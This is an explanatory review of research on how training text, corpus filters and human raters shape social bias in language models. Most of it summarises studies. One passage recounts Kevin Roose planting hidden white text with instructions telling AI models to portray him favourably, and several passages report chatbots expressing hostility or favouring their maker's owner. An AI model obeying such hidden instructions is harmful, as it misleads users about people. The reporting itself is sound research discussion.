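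Applying this to social groups requires data that show who made each choice and which group each answer favoured. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for biases that raters share, notes that its researchers know of no public preference dataset with both identified raters and answers that carry a marker of gender or race. They therefore planted a bias. Their starting model signed its answers with names from each group equally often, and simulated raters then favoured some names over others. After DPO, the models had picked up the bias in every setting tested. Because the starting model didn't favour either group's names, the bias must have come from the preference data. This establishes a cause without any attribution method, but only for a deliberately planted bias.

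Researchers studying real post-training data have mostly had to rely on counting examples, and Gadhia and colleagues could not explain from their counts why OLMo 3 wrote about more women after post-training. An influence estimate might have found examples that affected the result even though they mentioned none of the jobs studied, but nobody could have trusted the estimate without retraining the model to check it.

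### Checking an attribution

Retraining takes a lot of computing power, even to answer a small question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining, or one GPU running for almost eight months. Only the developer could run such a check on a commercial model whose training data is private.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) saved compute by repeating only a short stretch of pretraining. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, replaced selected documents in the next batch of data, and trained for another 150 to 500 steps. Repeated runs from the same checkpoint gave different results even with the same data in the same order, which they attribute to how training is split across processors. They therefore ran each condition several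 times and compared the averages.

Their main experiment tested facts, such as the capital of France, that a model had learned during that stretch of training. When they replaced every document that mentioned both France and Paris, or the equivalent pair for another fact, the model did worse on those facts. But its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always given the most common answer. To wipe out the learning, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

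The obvious documents were therefore only part of the cause. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier batches, or from documents that link the two names indirectly. A stereotype probably comes from even more text than knowledge of a capital city does, since people can express a stereotype without naming the trait, and sometimes without naming the group. Nadkarni and colleagues reduced gender bias in the same models by editing the pronouns in every document that mentioned certain jobs, not by tracing the bias to a few documents.

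## What happens when researchers change the text a model learns from?

Researchers can test whether text causes a bias by changing a whole category of text, without first finding the responsible documents. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with pronouns and jobs. Other teams have deleted sentences that praise "us" or attack "them", removed toxic text, and rewritten the motives that documents attribute to a group of people.

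### "We are" and "They are"

People tend to favour their own group and distrust others, even when the groups are based on something as trivial as which of two painters they prefer. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for the same tendency in 77 language models. They had each model write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and used a separate program to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They then compared the two sets, controlling for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

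The researchers could test 56 of the models, mostly base models, by giving them only the two opening words. All but four wrote more positively about "we" than about "they", and all but six wrote more negatively about "they". The researchers found the same slant in human-written sentences with the same openings from four web corpora used in pretraining. The preference for "we" was statistically indistinguishable from the human average in 44 of the models, and the negativity toward "they" was statistically indistinguishable from it in 42.

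| Who wrote the sentences | "We are" more likely to be positive by | "They are" more likely to be negative by |
|---|---|---|
| People, in four corpora | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models given only the opening words | 93% | 115% |
| 12 models before training on partisan tweets | 86% | 83% |
| The same 12 models afterwards | 361% | 550% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in real conversations | 86% | 158% |

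"More likely" here refers to odds. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, the odds of a negative sentence are one to four. Odds 83% higher for "They are" sentences would mean that about 31% of them are negative, and odds 550% higher would mean that about 62% are.

The first two rows show only that the models match their training text. To test for a cause, Hu and colleagues further trained 12 existing models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats, because training a set of models from scratch would have cost too much. They used the same next-word objective as in pretraining. Both slants grew in every model, and hostility to "they" grew most. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 model wrote about "the evil Democrats who have failed America". After training on Democratic tweets, it described some unnamed people as "just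 as despicable as Trump supporters".

#### Deleting the slanted sentences

The researchers then trained this smallest GPT-2 seven times, each time on a different version of the tweets. One version was complete. Three left out half of the positive sentences about "us", half of the negative sentences about "them", or half of both. The last three left out all of the sentences of one kind or both. Deleting half made little difference, and deleting all of one kind reduced the bias further. When both kinds were entirely deleted, the model was about as biased as the original GPT-2 or less so, and its preference for "we" almost disappeared.

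This is good evidence that the slanted sentences caused most of the increase, although none of the seven runs deleted the same number of random sentences for comparison. Deleting any text means training less on tweets, which would leave a model closer to the original, but that can't explain why the preference for "we" fell almost to nothing.

It is harder to explain why deleting half of the negative "they" sentences had only a weak effect. If the model simply copied the proportions in the tweets, its odds of writing such a sentence would have halved. Hu and colleagues chose the sentences to delete with a program that relies on lists of emotional words, so they probably missed hostile sentences that contain none. The model may also have learned hostility from the rest of the tweets.

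The models are old (GPT-2 dates from 2019), and the largest of the 12 has only 3 billion parameters. Training on tweets is also only a stand-in for pretraining. The tweets came last and all together, while in a pretraining corpus they would be scattered among billions of other pages, so the experiment may overstate their usual effect. Because "they" could be anyone, the test measures a general suspicion of outsiders rather than the treatment of any particular group.

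The slant also appears outside the laboratory. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, both the models and their users wrote more warmly about "us" than about "them", and the users were more hostile to "them" than the models were. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports a similar slant in Chinese-language models, several of which wrote more toxic sentences after the feminine word for "they" than after the default one.

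The earlier paper *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) measured the political leanings of language models, then tested hate-speech and misinformation detectors built on them. The models' leanings reinforced the polarisation in their pretraining text, and the detectors' predictions inherited social biases from the models. Because a hate-speech detector can determine whose posts a website removes, bias in its predictions is closer to unequal treatment than bias in the tone of a sentence is.

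### Training from scratch on edited text

Very small models make it practical to change the pretraining text itself. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Each takes about 30 GPU-hours to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older and widely studied model with a similar design. Both kinds of model learn to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Because training took so little compute, the researchers could do the control runs that Hu and colleagues lacked.

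In their corpus, words for men were twice as common as words for women. They added a copy of every gendered sentence with the genders swapped, which balanced the corpus but made it 59% longer. As a control, they trained another model on the corpus plus an equal number of duplicated random sentences. They measured bias by the average score on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the two collections of sentence pairs that Yahia and colleagues also used. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. The result held when they repeated the balanced training with four random seeds.

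They then deleted the 3.39% of sentences that automatic classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. This substantially reduced the bias score, while deleting an equal number of harmless sentences did not. Both deletions slightly lowered the model's scores on tests of grammar and general knowledge, so the drop in bias doesn't seem to come from the model simply learning less.

Rewriting the toxic sentences politely worked much less well than deleting them. The researchers had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, do the rewriting, and suspect that it added its own biases. Another possible reason is that they told it to keep the meaning, and a polite claim that some group is dishonest still links that group with dishonesty. If this explanation is right, a filter for rude words will leave many stereotypes in place.

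The toxicity experiment needs repeating with different random seeds, because the researchers varied the seed only in the gender experiment, and Yahia and colleagues found that the seed alone can noticeably change such scores.

The most effective edit, which was also the least targeted, used a language model to randomly swap references to race and gender throughout the corpus, so that each topic appeared about equally often with each group. This reduced bias more than adding gender-swapped copies did, and slightly improved the general performance of the model trained on the text. All of these results concern associations, because models this small can't handle realistic decisions about loans or patients.

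Training a model on a small, well-understood corpus does not by itself show what the corpus caused. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and Mary Shelley. They analyzed it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran 665 short prompts, such as "The girl" and "His wife", and looked for features that were active more often when a prompt involved one of 11 themes, such as marriage, class or duty. The number of such features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, and the clearest themes concerned gender and family.

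The model was trained only on the novels, and it evidently represents these themes. But a model trained on almost any English text would probably develop features for men, women and families. To find what is particular to these novels, Mahran and Simbeck would have needed a second model trained on different books or on an edited version of the same ones.

### Sorting text by how it portrays a group

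Word counts can't distinguish insults from pleas for tolerance. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead labelled sentences by the attitude they express. The sentences came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in most pretraining corpora.

The method first uses a small model to check whether a word such as "Asian" or "blind" refers to people, which rules out "Asian cuisine" and "blind date". A second small model then labels whether the sentence portrays the group positively, neutrally or negatively. Both learned from labels written by a larger language model, so they may share that model's biases.

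Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. This fits arctotherium's finding that most models valued white lives least. It doesn't show that one caused the other, but it suggests how that could happen. Writers often don't mention a person's race when the person is white, but tend to mention it when the subject is racism. A model could then learn a negative association with the word "white" that it wouldn't apply to an applicant called Greg.

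Udagawa and colleagues tried to balance the corpus by deleting negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. "Supremacist" then appeared in sentences about white people 19% as often as before, and "terrorist" appeared in sentences about Arab people 46% as often. Positive words such as "hospitality" became slightly more common. The researchers didn't train a model on the balanced text, so it's unknown whether these changes would affect a model's behaviour.

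Balancing in this way would also remove a lot of accurate reporting. The words most typical of negative sentences about Black people include "cops", "breathe", "misconduct" and "falsely", so many of these sentences probably describe police violence against Black people. A model trained without them would learn less about discrimination and might be worse at recognising it.

### What corpus filters remove

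Developers already filter their corpora, usually to remove harmful or low-quality text rather than to treat groups evenly. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven of these filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. The banned-word list used to filter C4, the web corpus Dodge and colleagues examined, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornography explains some of the gap, since the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed were most often pornographic actors.

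Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters worsen women's underrepresentation. The direction is consistent, but by their counts, the effect is very small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before the banned-word filter and 21.2% after it.

Quality filters removed far more text and had the opposite effect. One, which favoured pages similar to those Reddit users had recommended, deleted about 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women, which would raise women's overall share of mentions to nearly 25%. But it kept 69% of the sentences the harm filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences, so a larger share of the remaining text would be harmful.

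Counting famous names can't show whether filters remove writing by minorities themselves. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for documents in African American English (AAE) in 12 pretraining corpora. By their counts, C4's banned-word list removed 37% of the AAE documents but less than 8% of documents overall, which supports Dodge and colleagues' earlier finding. Most of the 16 filters they tested were also more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in AAE.

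These figures depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample of documents labelled as AAE, they found features of the dialect in under half, and the classifier was least accurate where its confidence was highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate, but the annotators rarely agreed about which texts were stereotyped or inappropriate. Keeping more of the texts that the classifier labels as AAE would therefore not guarantee a better portrayal of AAE speakers.

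Developers now filter training text less for banned words and more for a preferred kind of writing. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how the developers of FineWeb, a large open corpus, made an educational version of it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded sample pages for educational value, a small classifier learned to predict the grades, and the developers kept pages that scored at least 3. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American English accounts for about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in the educational version, roughly a thirtyfold drop. Developers still use this classifier. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on a small language model, reports applying it to web pages and raising the required score later in training.

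Another popular filter comes from DCLM, a project that compares ways of selecting training text. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its classifier learned to recognize good text from synthetic instructions and answers and from top-rated replies in a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Pages that resemble helpful explanations score well, so a conversation between friends will tend to score badly in any dialect.

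Educational filtering lowered stereotype scores in Yahia and colleagues' comparison of data recipes, but the same kind of filter seems to remove nearly all African American English (AAE). Neither Deas and colleagues nor Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether that loss makes a model treat AAE speakers worse, because they measured the corpora and didn't train models on them.

### From descriptions to decisions

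The most direct experiment would change only how a group is described, then test how a model treats its members. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson did this for people who use AI chatbots in *Social Priors* (2026). They started from 1,625 realistic situations, such as a researcher using a chatbot to review the literature, and had a language model write four matched versions of documents about them. In one version, most users want to help others, so researchers review the literature to make findings accessible. In another, most users exploit others, so researchers leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the third, users have legitimate personal goals, and in the fourth, they have no motive beyond finishing the task.

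Each version had 12,358 training documents, with the same topics, formats and outlines across versions. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, on each version, using a different random seed for each copy. Each copy then played a trust game in which it received $10 and could send any amount of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it.

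In one comparison, the other player had a record of ten generous exchanges. Copies trained on the hostile documents sent $7.30 when the player was labeled "a person" but $3.70 when the player was labeled a chatbot user. Copies trained on the kind documents sent about $8.60 in both cases. This is a matched-pair test, since only the label changed, and the training text caused the unequal treatment.

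The hostile copies sent 8 cents to a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. They therefore distrusted people in particular, and were not just unwilling to part with money.

The effect extended to ordinary requests. The hostile copies attributed bad intentions to the people making 78% of harmless requests, while no other version did so for more than 2%. They gave slightly less help than the original model with harmless requests (0.79 against 0.87 on a scale from refusal to full assistance) but more with malicious ones (0.27 against 0.03), so a low opinion of a group did not always lead to less help for its members. Perhaps documents that present exploitation as normal made malicious requests seem ordinary.

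In further controls, training on stories about misbehaving AI did not produce the same beliefs about users, and training on accounts of blameless misfortune did not make the model suspicious, so a gloomy tone was not enough to cause the effect. When the hostile documents made up only 1% of the training text and ordinary web text the rest, agreement with their claims about users was still 64.4%, compared with 13.3% for web text alone.

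When the model had no information about the other player's record, even the hostile copies sent more money than the original Qwen, so the extra training must have changed more than trust. The main differences in beliefs and in money sent to strangers also appeared in a second model, OLMo 3.1, but its hostile copies predicted they would get slightly more money back than its kind ones did. The documents were also unnaturally uniform, with thousands repeating one view of users, and like the partisan tweets, they were used in training after pretraining.

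Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment of this kind on a nationality, religion or ethnic group, with matched descriptions in the training text and decisions about loans, jobs or medical care as the outcome. The effect could be weaker for these groups, because developers train assistants specifically not to discriminate by race or religion and have had less reason to protect chatbot users from prejudice. It could also be stronger, because a few thousand new documents about an ethnic group would add to associations the model already learned from the rest of its corpus.

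## Does what is written about a named person change how models treat that person?

If Anna Keller and Amina Yusuf submit loan applications that are identical except for their names, any difference in how a model treats them must come from what the names suggest, because it has no other information about either woman. If the applicant is Elon Musk, however, the model has been trained on a vast number of sentences about him, so changing the name would also change all the facts it associates with the applicant. Some of those facts may justify unequal treatment. For example, a model that rates a convicted fraudster as less trustworthy than other people is using relevant information from its training data. To show that hostile writing makes a model treat someone unfairly, researchers would have to separate the effect of what the person did from the effect of how people wrote about it.

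### Ranking prominent people

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), in *AI Values Dashboard*, rank prominent people in technology, politics, the media and AI by how strongly language models favour them. They report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". The method notes, in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, list six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and four questions about each pair of people:

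- If the model could work for and support only one of them, whom would it choose?
- Whose growing influence on the world would it welcome more?
- Whom does it trust more to do the right thing?
- Whom does it care about more?

The researchers put each question to the model twice for every possible pair, once in each order. The model writes a brief reason and then picks a person, but the longer reasoning that many models can do before they answer is switched off. A Bradley–Terry fit, the method that turns raters' choices into reward scores, then gives each person a strength, which the researchers rescale to look like a chess rating:

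Elo = 1500 + 400 × strength / ln(10)

The formula predicts that the model will pick the higher-rated of two people 64% of the time if they are 100 points apart, and 91% of the time if they are 400 points apart. The scores are relative, so the model may still describe the person at the bottom of a list warmly. The method will produce a ranking of almost anything, and the dashboard includes one of Pokémon. The method builds on the exchange-rate method, but its questions don't involve quantities, so the scores can't be converted into numbers of lives or dollars.

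Results for a single pair are unreliable because the model is asked only once in each order. Suppose a model would pick one senator over another 64% of the time. If the two answers are independent, there is a 41% chance that both favour this senator, a 46% chance that they split, and a 13% chance that both favour the other one, in which case the published result would be the reverse of the model's actual preference. Overall scores are more reliable because they combine many more answers. On a list of 100 people, each person's score for one question would rest on up to 198.

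Refusals could distort the scores more, because the researchers exclude them. If a model refuses to choose between two politicians but will compare either with a scientist, the politicians' scores depend entirely on comparisons with people outside politics.

The four questions also measure different things. Trust depends on a person's record, so a model could reasonably trust one senator more than another while caring equally about both. The question about caring comes closest to testing whether the model values people's welfare equally. The dashboard gives a separate ranking for each question, so readers can check whether the answers agree.

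In a simpler demonstration, the US nonprofit CivAI let users put the same questions to 20 models. One question asked for the model's favourite person among Mahatma Gandhi and the technology executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* reports that in ten test runs, nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, both from Musk's company xAI, picked Musk every time, but xAI's older Grok-3 preferred Gandhi.

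Most developers' training data presumably contains much of the same writing about Musk, so that writing is unlikely to explain why only these two models chose him. Grok 4.1 Fast gave a different reason, that Musk leads the company that built it. This may be true, but Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed that a model's stated reason is weak evidence. A better test would be to tell another company's model that it is Grok, and to tell Grok that another company built it. CivAI's *AI Opinions* reports that the same model gives different answers depending on the role it is told to play, so the preference for Musk might well depend on whether a model is told it is Grok.

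Arctotherium found the closely related Grok 4 Fast unusually egalitarian, so a model can apparently treat groups even-handedly while similar models strongly favour one individual.

It's also unclear how far such preferences affect what a model does. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used Bradley–Terry fits to rank how strongly models express abstract values, such as respect for copyright. The rankings sometimes predicted the models' behaviour on other questions, but not consistently. The dashboard doesn't include practical tasks involving the people it ranks, such as writing a reference for them or summarising an accusation against them.

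### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, wrote about a strange conversation with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Within weeks, Microsoft changed the chatbot so users could no longer bring out this persona. Roose later found that other chatbots described him unfavourably. When he asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him, it answered "I hate Kevin Roose", according to *How To Get Hated by AI*.

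Price (2024), in *New York Times Writer Exposes How AI Models Can Be Fooled*, reports Roose's belief that developers trained later models on his article, and that the models learned to associate his name with the demise of a well-known chatbot. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," he wrote. Price presents the explanation as a theory, while *How To Get Hated by AI* states it as fact. The hostile answers came after the article, but that doesn't show that the article caused them. A model can also produce the words "I hate" without regarding anyone as a threat.

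The models may instead have been imitating Sydney. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes how Sydney's messages spread through social networks, blogs and newspapers into the training data of later models, which can now imitate the persona. Those messages were often hostile, and not only to Roose. Fortune (2023) quotes Sydney telling a user named Gupta in November 2022, "You are either foolish or hopeless." If someone asks a model how it feels about Roose, his name may lead it to answer as Sydney would.

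Both explanations involve training text, but they predict different behaviour. If the model learned a low opinion of Roose, it should also give him a worse reference or a less generous summary of his work. If it is imitating Sydney, the hostility should mostly appear in conversations about chatbots and their feelings. Researchers could test these predictions on existing models. They could also put Roose's question to models whose training text ends before February 2023, and ask Llama 3 about other journalists who wrote about Sydney.

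Roose tried to improve his reputation with the chatbots. Experts advised him to get favourable information about himself onto websites that AI systems often use as sources. He also put white text on his website's white background, where programs could read it but human visitors couldn't see it, and added coded instructions telling AI models to portray him favourably. Price reports that Roose showed how simple it is to manipulate chatbots this way. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, had already predicted the tactic and called it "Answer Engine Optimization".

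Hidden text of this kind affects a chatbot that searches the web while it answers. It doesn't change the underlying model, though a developer may later train a new model on the page. We therefore learn little from the trick about why the models were hostile, because flattering search results could outweigh a bad impression from any source.

### Who gets credit for a quotation

A model can also disadvantage a person by leaving out their name. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models credit quotations to their authors. Models recognise famous authors more often, and the most famous authors in quotation collections are disproportionately white men, so the researchers built AttriBench, a dataset that balances fame across groups.

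The researchers measured an author's fame by the number of Google results for their name. They matched each Black woman in the data with a Black man, a white woman and a white man of similar fame, which gave them 742 authors in each group. A typical author had about 107,000 results. The average number of results is almost identical across the groups, although the numbers within a match typically differ by a factor of about two.

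When asked directly who wrote a quotation, even the best models were right only about a quarter of the time. All 11 models were most accurate for white men. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for white men than for every other group. In a second dataset, which balanced fame across four racial groups, nine models identified white authors at least twice as often as Asian or Latino ones.

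Berman and colleagues then asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written, without asking who wrote it. One version of the prompt contained only the quotation. The other also contained five quotations with their authors' names, including the quotation in question. The table shows how often three of the models failed to give credit, which means naming nobody in the first version and not naming the right author in the second.

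| Model | Prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Quotation only | 27.6% | 37.6% | 39.6% | 43.2% |
| GLM-5 | Author supplied | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Quotation only | 54.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Author supplied | 17.2% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Quotation only | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
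| Llama 4 Maverick | Author supplied | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |

For GLM-5 and DeepSeek, the gap almost disappears when the model is given the author's name, so most of it probably reflects which authors the models could recall. Even with the name, Llama 4 failed to credit Black women 10 points more often than white men, which is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. DeepSeek also looks less even-handed in the second dataset, where it failed to credit 23.8% of quotations from Asian authors and 15.0% of those from white authors when given the name.

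Balancing the authors' fame doesn't make their quotations equally well known. One novelist's best-known line may appear on thousands of quotation websites, while an equally famous novelist has no line that people repeat. Google results also include pages about other people with the same name, and they don't show what was in a model's training data. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture fame perfectly. For a model with a public corpus, researchers could count how often each quotation appears next to its author's name. If white men's quotations appear with their names more often, the training text could produce the gap even if it contained nothing negative about anyone else.

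Changing the name on the same piece of writing would be a cleaner test. Berman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jiangen He did this with academic references. The models were more likely to cite a reference when its authors had men's names than when they had women's names.

### Training text, web search and developers' rules

Web search is the easiest of the possible causes to test. If a chatbot describes someone harshly only when search is on, the cause is probably a page it retrieved. If the description stays the same with search off, it must come from training or the developer's instructions.

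The effect of developers' rules is harder to isolate, because companies rarely publish everything they tell a model or train it to do. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* offers indirect evidence from a Washington Post investigation, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning answer in 80%. The two models presumably learned from much of the same public web, so the companies' choices after pretraining are a likely reason for the difference. A company that trains its model to present both sides on policy may also train it to avoid taking sides between politicians, regardless of what was written about them in the training data.

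Models don't always turn out as their developers intended, though. The social media company Gab says it built its model, Arya, with "Christian values and conservative principles", but in the same investigation, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

Researchers could rule out most of these causes by using invented people, because no website describes them, no developer has a rule about them, and the model has not encountered them before. Researchers already train models on biographies of people who don't exist, mostly to study how models recall and forget facts. To study treatment, they could invent two reporters with identical careers and write admiring articles about one and contemptuous articles about the other. They would train a second copy of the model on the same articles with the names exchanged, in case one name sounds better. Both copies would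 then assess identical job applications from the two reporters. Another version could add an offence to one reporter's record but keep the articles neutral in tone, to test whether the model responds to what people did or to how writers feel about them.

Kumar and colleagues' results for chatbot users suggest that such articles could have an effect. But the documents in that study described a whole category of people, and even in the diluted version they made up 1% of the training text. A few articles about one person, among the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus, would make up a share millions of times smaller.

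## Whose judgments go into human feedback, and do they change the result?

A single rater can have a lot of influence on human feedback, whereas a single writer has almost none on a pretraining corpus. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, averaging more than 800 prompts each. Their rankings had a large effect. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

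Most of those contractors were English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). Ouyang and colleagues published their raters' demographics, but most developers of human-written preference datasets since then have not.

Many raters find the work through online platforms such as Prolific and Surge AI. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), US raters earned at least $15.50 an hour to chat with two models at once and pick the better response at each turn. The instructions raters get vary a lot. Ouyang and colleagues' form had a box for marking answers as denigrating, while Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately didn't define a good answer and let people rate answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".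 A detailed definition should make raters more consistent, but partly by having them apply the developer's judgment instead of their own.

### Seven against three

Suppose ten people rate how offensive a joke about immigrants is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The seven who aren't immigrants give it 1, and the three who are give it 5. A majority vote records a 1 and discards the immigrants' ratings. The average is 2.2, but eight ratings of 2 and two of 3 would give the same result, so the average doesn't distinguish a joke that deeply offends some people from one that everybody finds slightly offensive. Keeping all ten ratings preserves the split, but the dataset must also record who gave each rating to show that the three who objected are the people the joke is about.

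Comparisons between two answers have the same problem. If seven raters prefer answer A and three prefer B, a majority vote records a win for A, exactly as if all ten had agreed. Even if the developer keeps every vote, so that the gap between the two scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, the final stage of training can wipe out the minority's preference. In theory, both DPO and reinforcement learning lead to

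new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by almost 5,000. A model that used to write A and B equally often would end up writing A more than 99.9% of the time.

Real training usually stops before that point, but the simulation in *BA-DPO* came close to it. Of its 60 artificial raters, 40 favoured answers signed with names typical of Black Americans and 20 leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the name, the answer with the Black-coded name won about 67% of the votes. After DPO, the smaller of two models used such names 99.1% of the time, up from 51.7%, so the 20 dissenting raters had almost no effect. A corrected version of DPO, which estimates how far raters favour a given type of name and discounts their votes accordingly, brought the figure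 down to about 60%. But the developer has to specify in advance which feature to treat as a bias.

### Raters' identities and beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, five of which were hostile to Black people. The raters' own views on race best predicted their ratings of those five. People who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Conservatives also gave lower ratings than liberals.

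Raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of at most 0.15. A developer who recruits equal numbers of Black and white raters could therefore still get very different labels depending on what those raters believe. The first study used only a few posts, but a second one, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found links between beliefs and ratings in the same direction, though fewer were clear. Raters with more racist beliefs were also more likely to call African American English toxic.

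Sap and colleagues then checked PerspectiveAPI, a popular program for detecting toxic comments. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs than to other people's ratings. This doesn't show that such people labelled its training data, since a program that relies on rude words to detect toxicity would also miss politely worded racism.

Kirk and colleagues tried to widen the range of people who give feedback. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 models about subjects of their own choosing. The participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They gave an average rating of 54 to whether a model aligns with their values, and individual ratings varied widely. So the choice of raters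 probably matters little for a question about the boiling point of water and a great deal for one about abortion. Even this sample leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) used a larger sample of 23,404 people in the UK and the US, recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and location, to compare 28 models.

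### Training the same model on different people's feedback

These studies show that raters disagree, but not whether their disagreements affect a trained model. To test this, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The raters judged answers that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black raters found them 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did, and conservatives about 27% more than liberals did.

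The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives', and the gap between copies trained on white and Black raters' feedback was 0.046. These differences are roughly three to five percentage points.

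In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. This is plausible, since stricter raters give a model more to correct. But the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, and a judge whose standard for emotional awareness was closer to that of the Black raters might have ranked the models differently. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so no group's feedback represents a single shared view.

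Ali and colleagues combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on each version, and compared these models with untrained ones. How the ratings were combined had a larger effect than the raters' gender.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| The first rater's only | −0.146 |
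| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Some of these differences may come from the amount of training data. Each answer had about three raters, and they agreed completely only about 15% of the time, so the last method left very little to train on. The amount of data can't explain why averaging did much better than majority voting, because both produce one rating per answer. But when two raters agree and a third strongly objects, the objection changes the average and not the majority vote.

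Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, compared more groups but used survey answers instead of live raters. For each of 13 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes, they took the group's most common answer to each of several hundred survey questions. They had a language model write short replies arguing for each possible answer, then used DPO to train four models to prefer the replies that matched a given group's answers. When the groups being compared had different most common answers, the trained models picked the answer of the group they were trained to match 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1%.

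Equal amounts of training didn't help all groups equally. The models' match with Democrats' answers improved by 6.1 percentage points more than their match with Republicans', and their match with women's answers improved by 6.3 points more than their match with men's. Differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason for the uneven gains is that some groups' answers were already closer to the original model's. A developer who gives every group the same share of the feedback can still end up with a model that represents some groups better than others.

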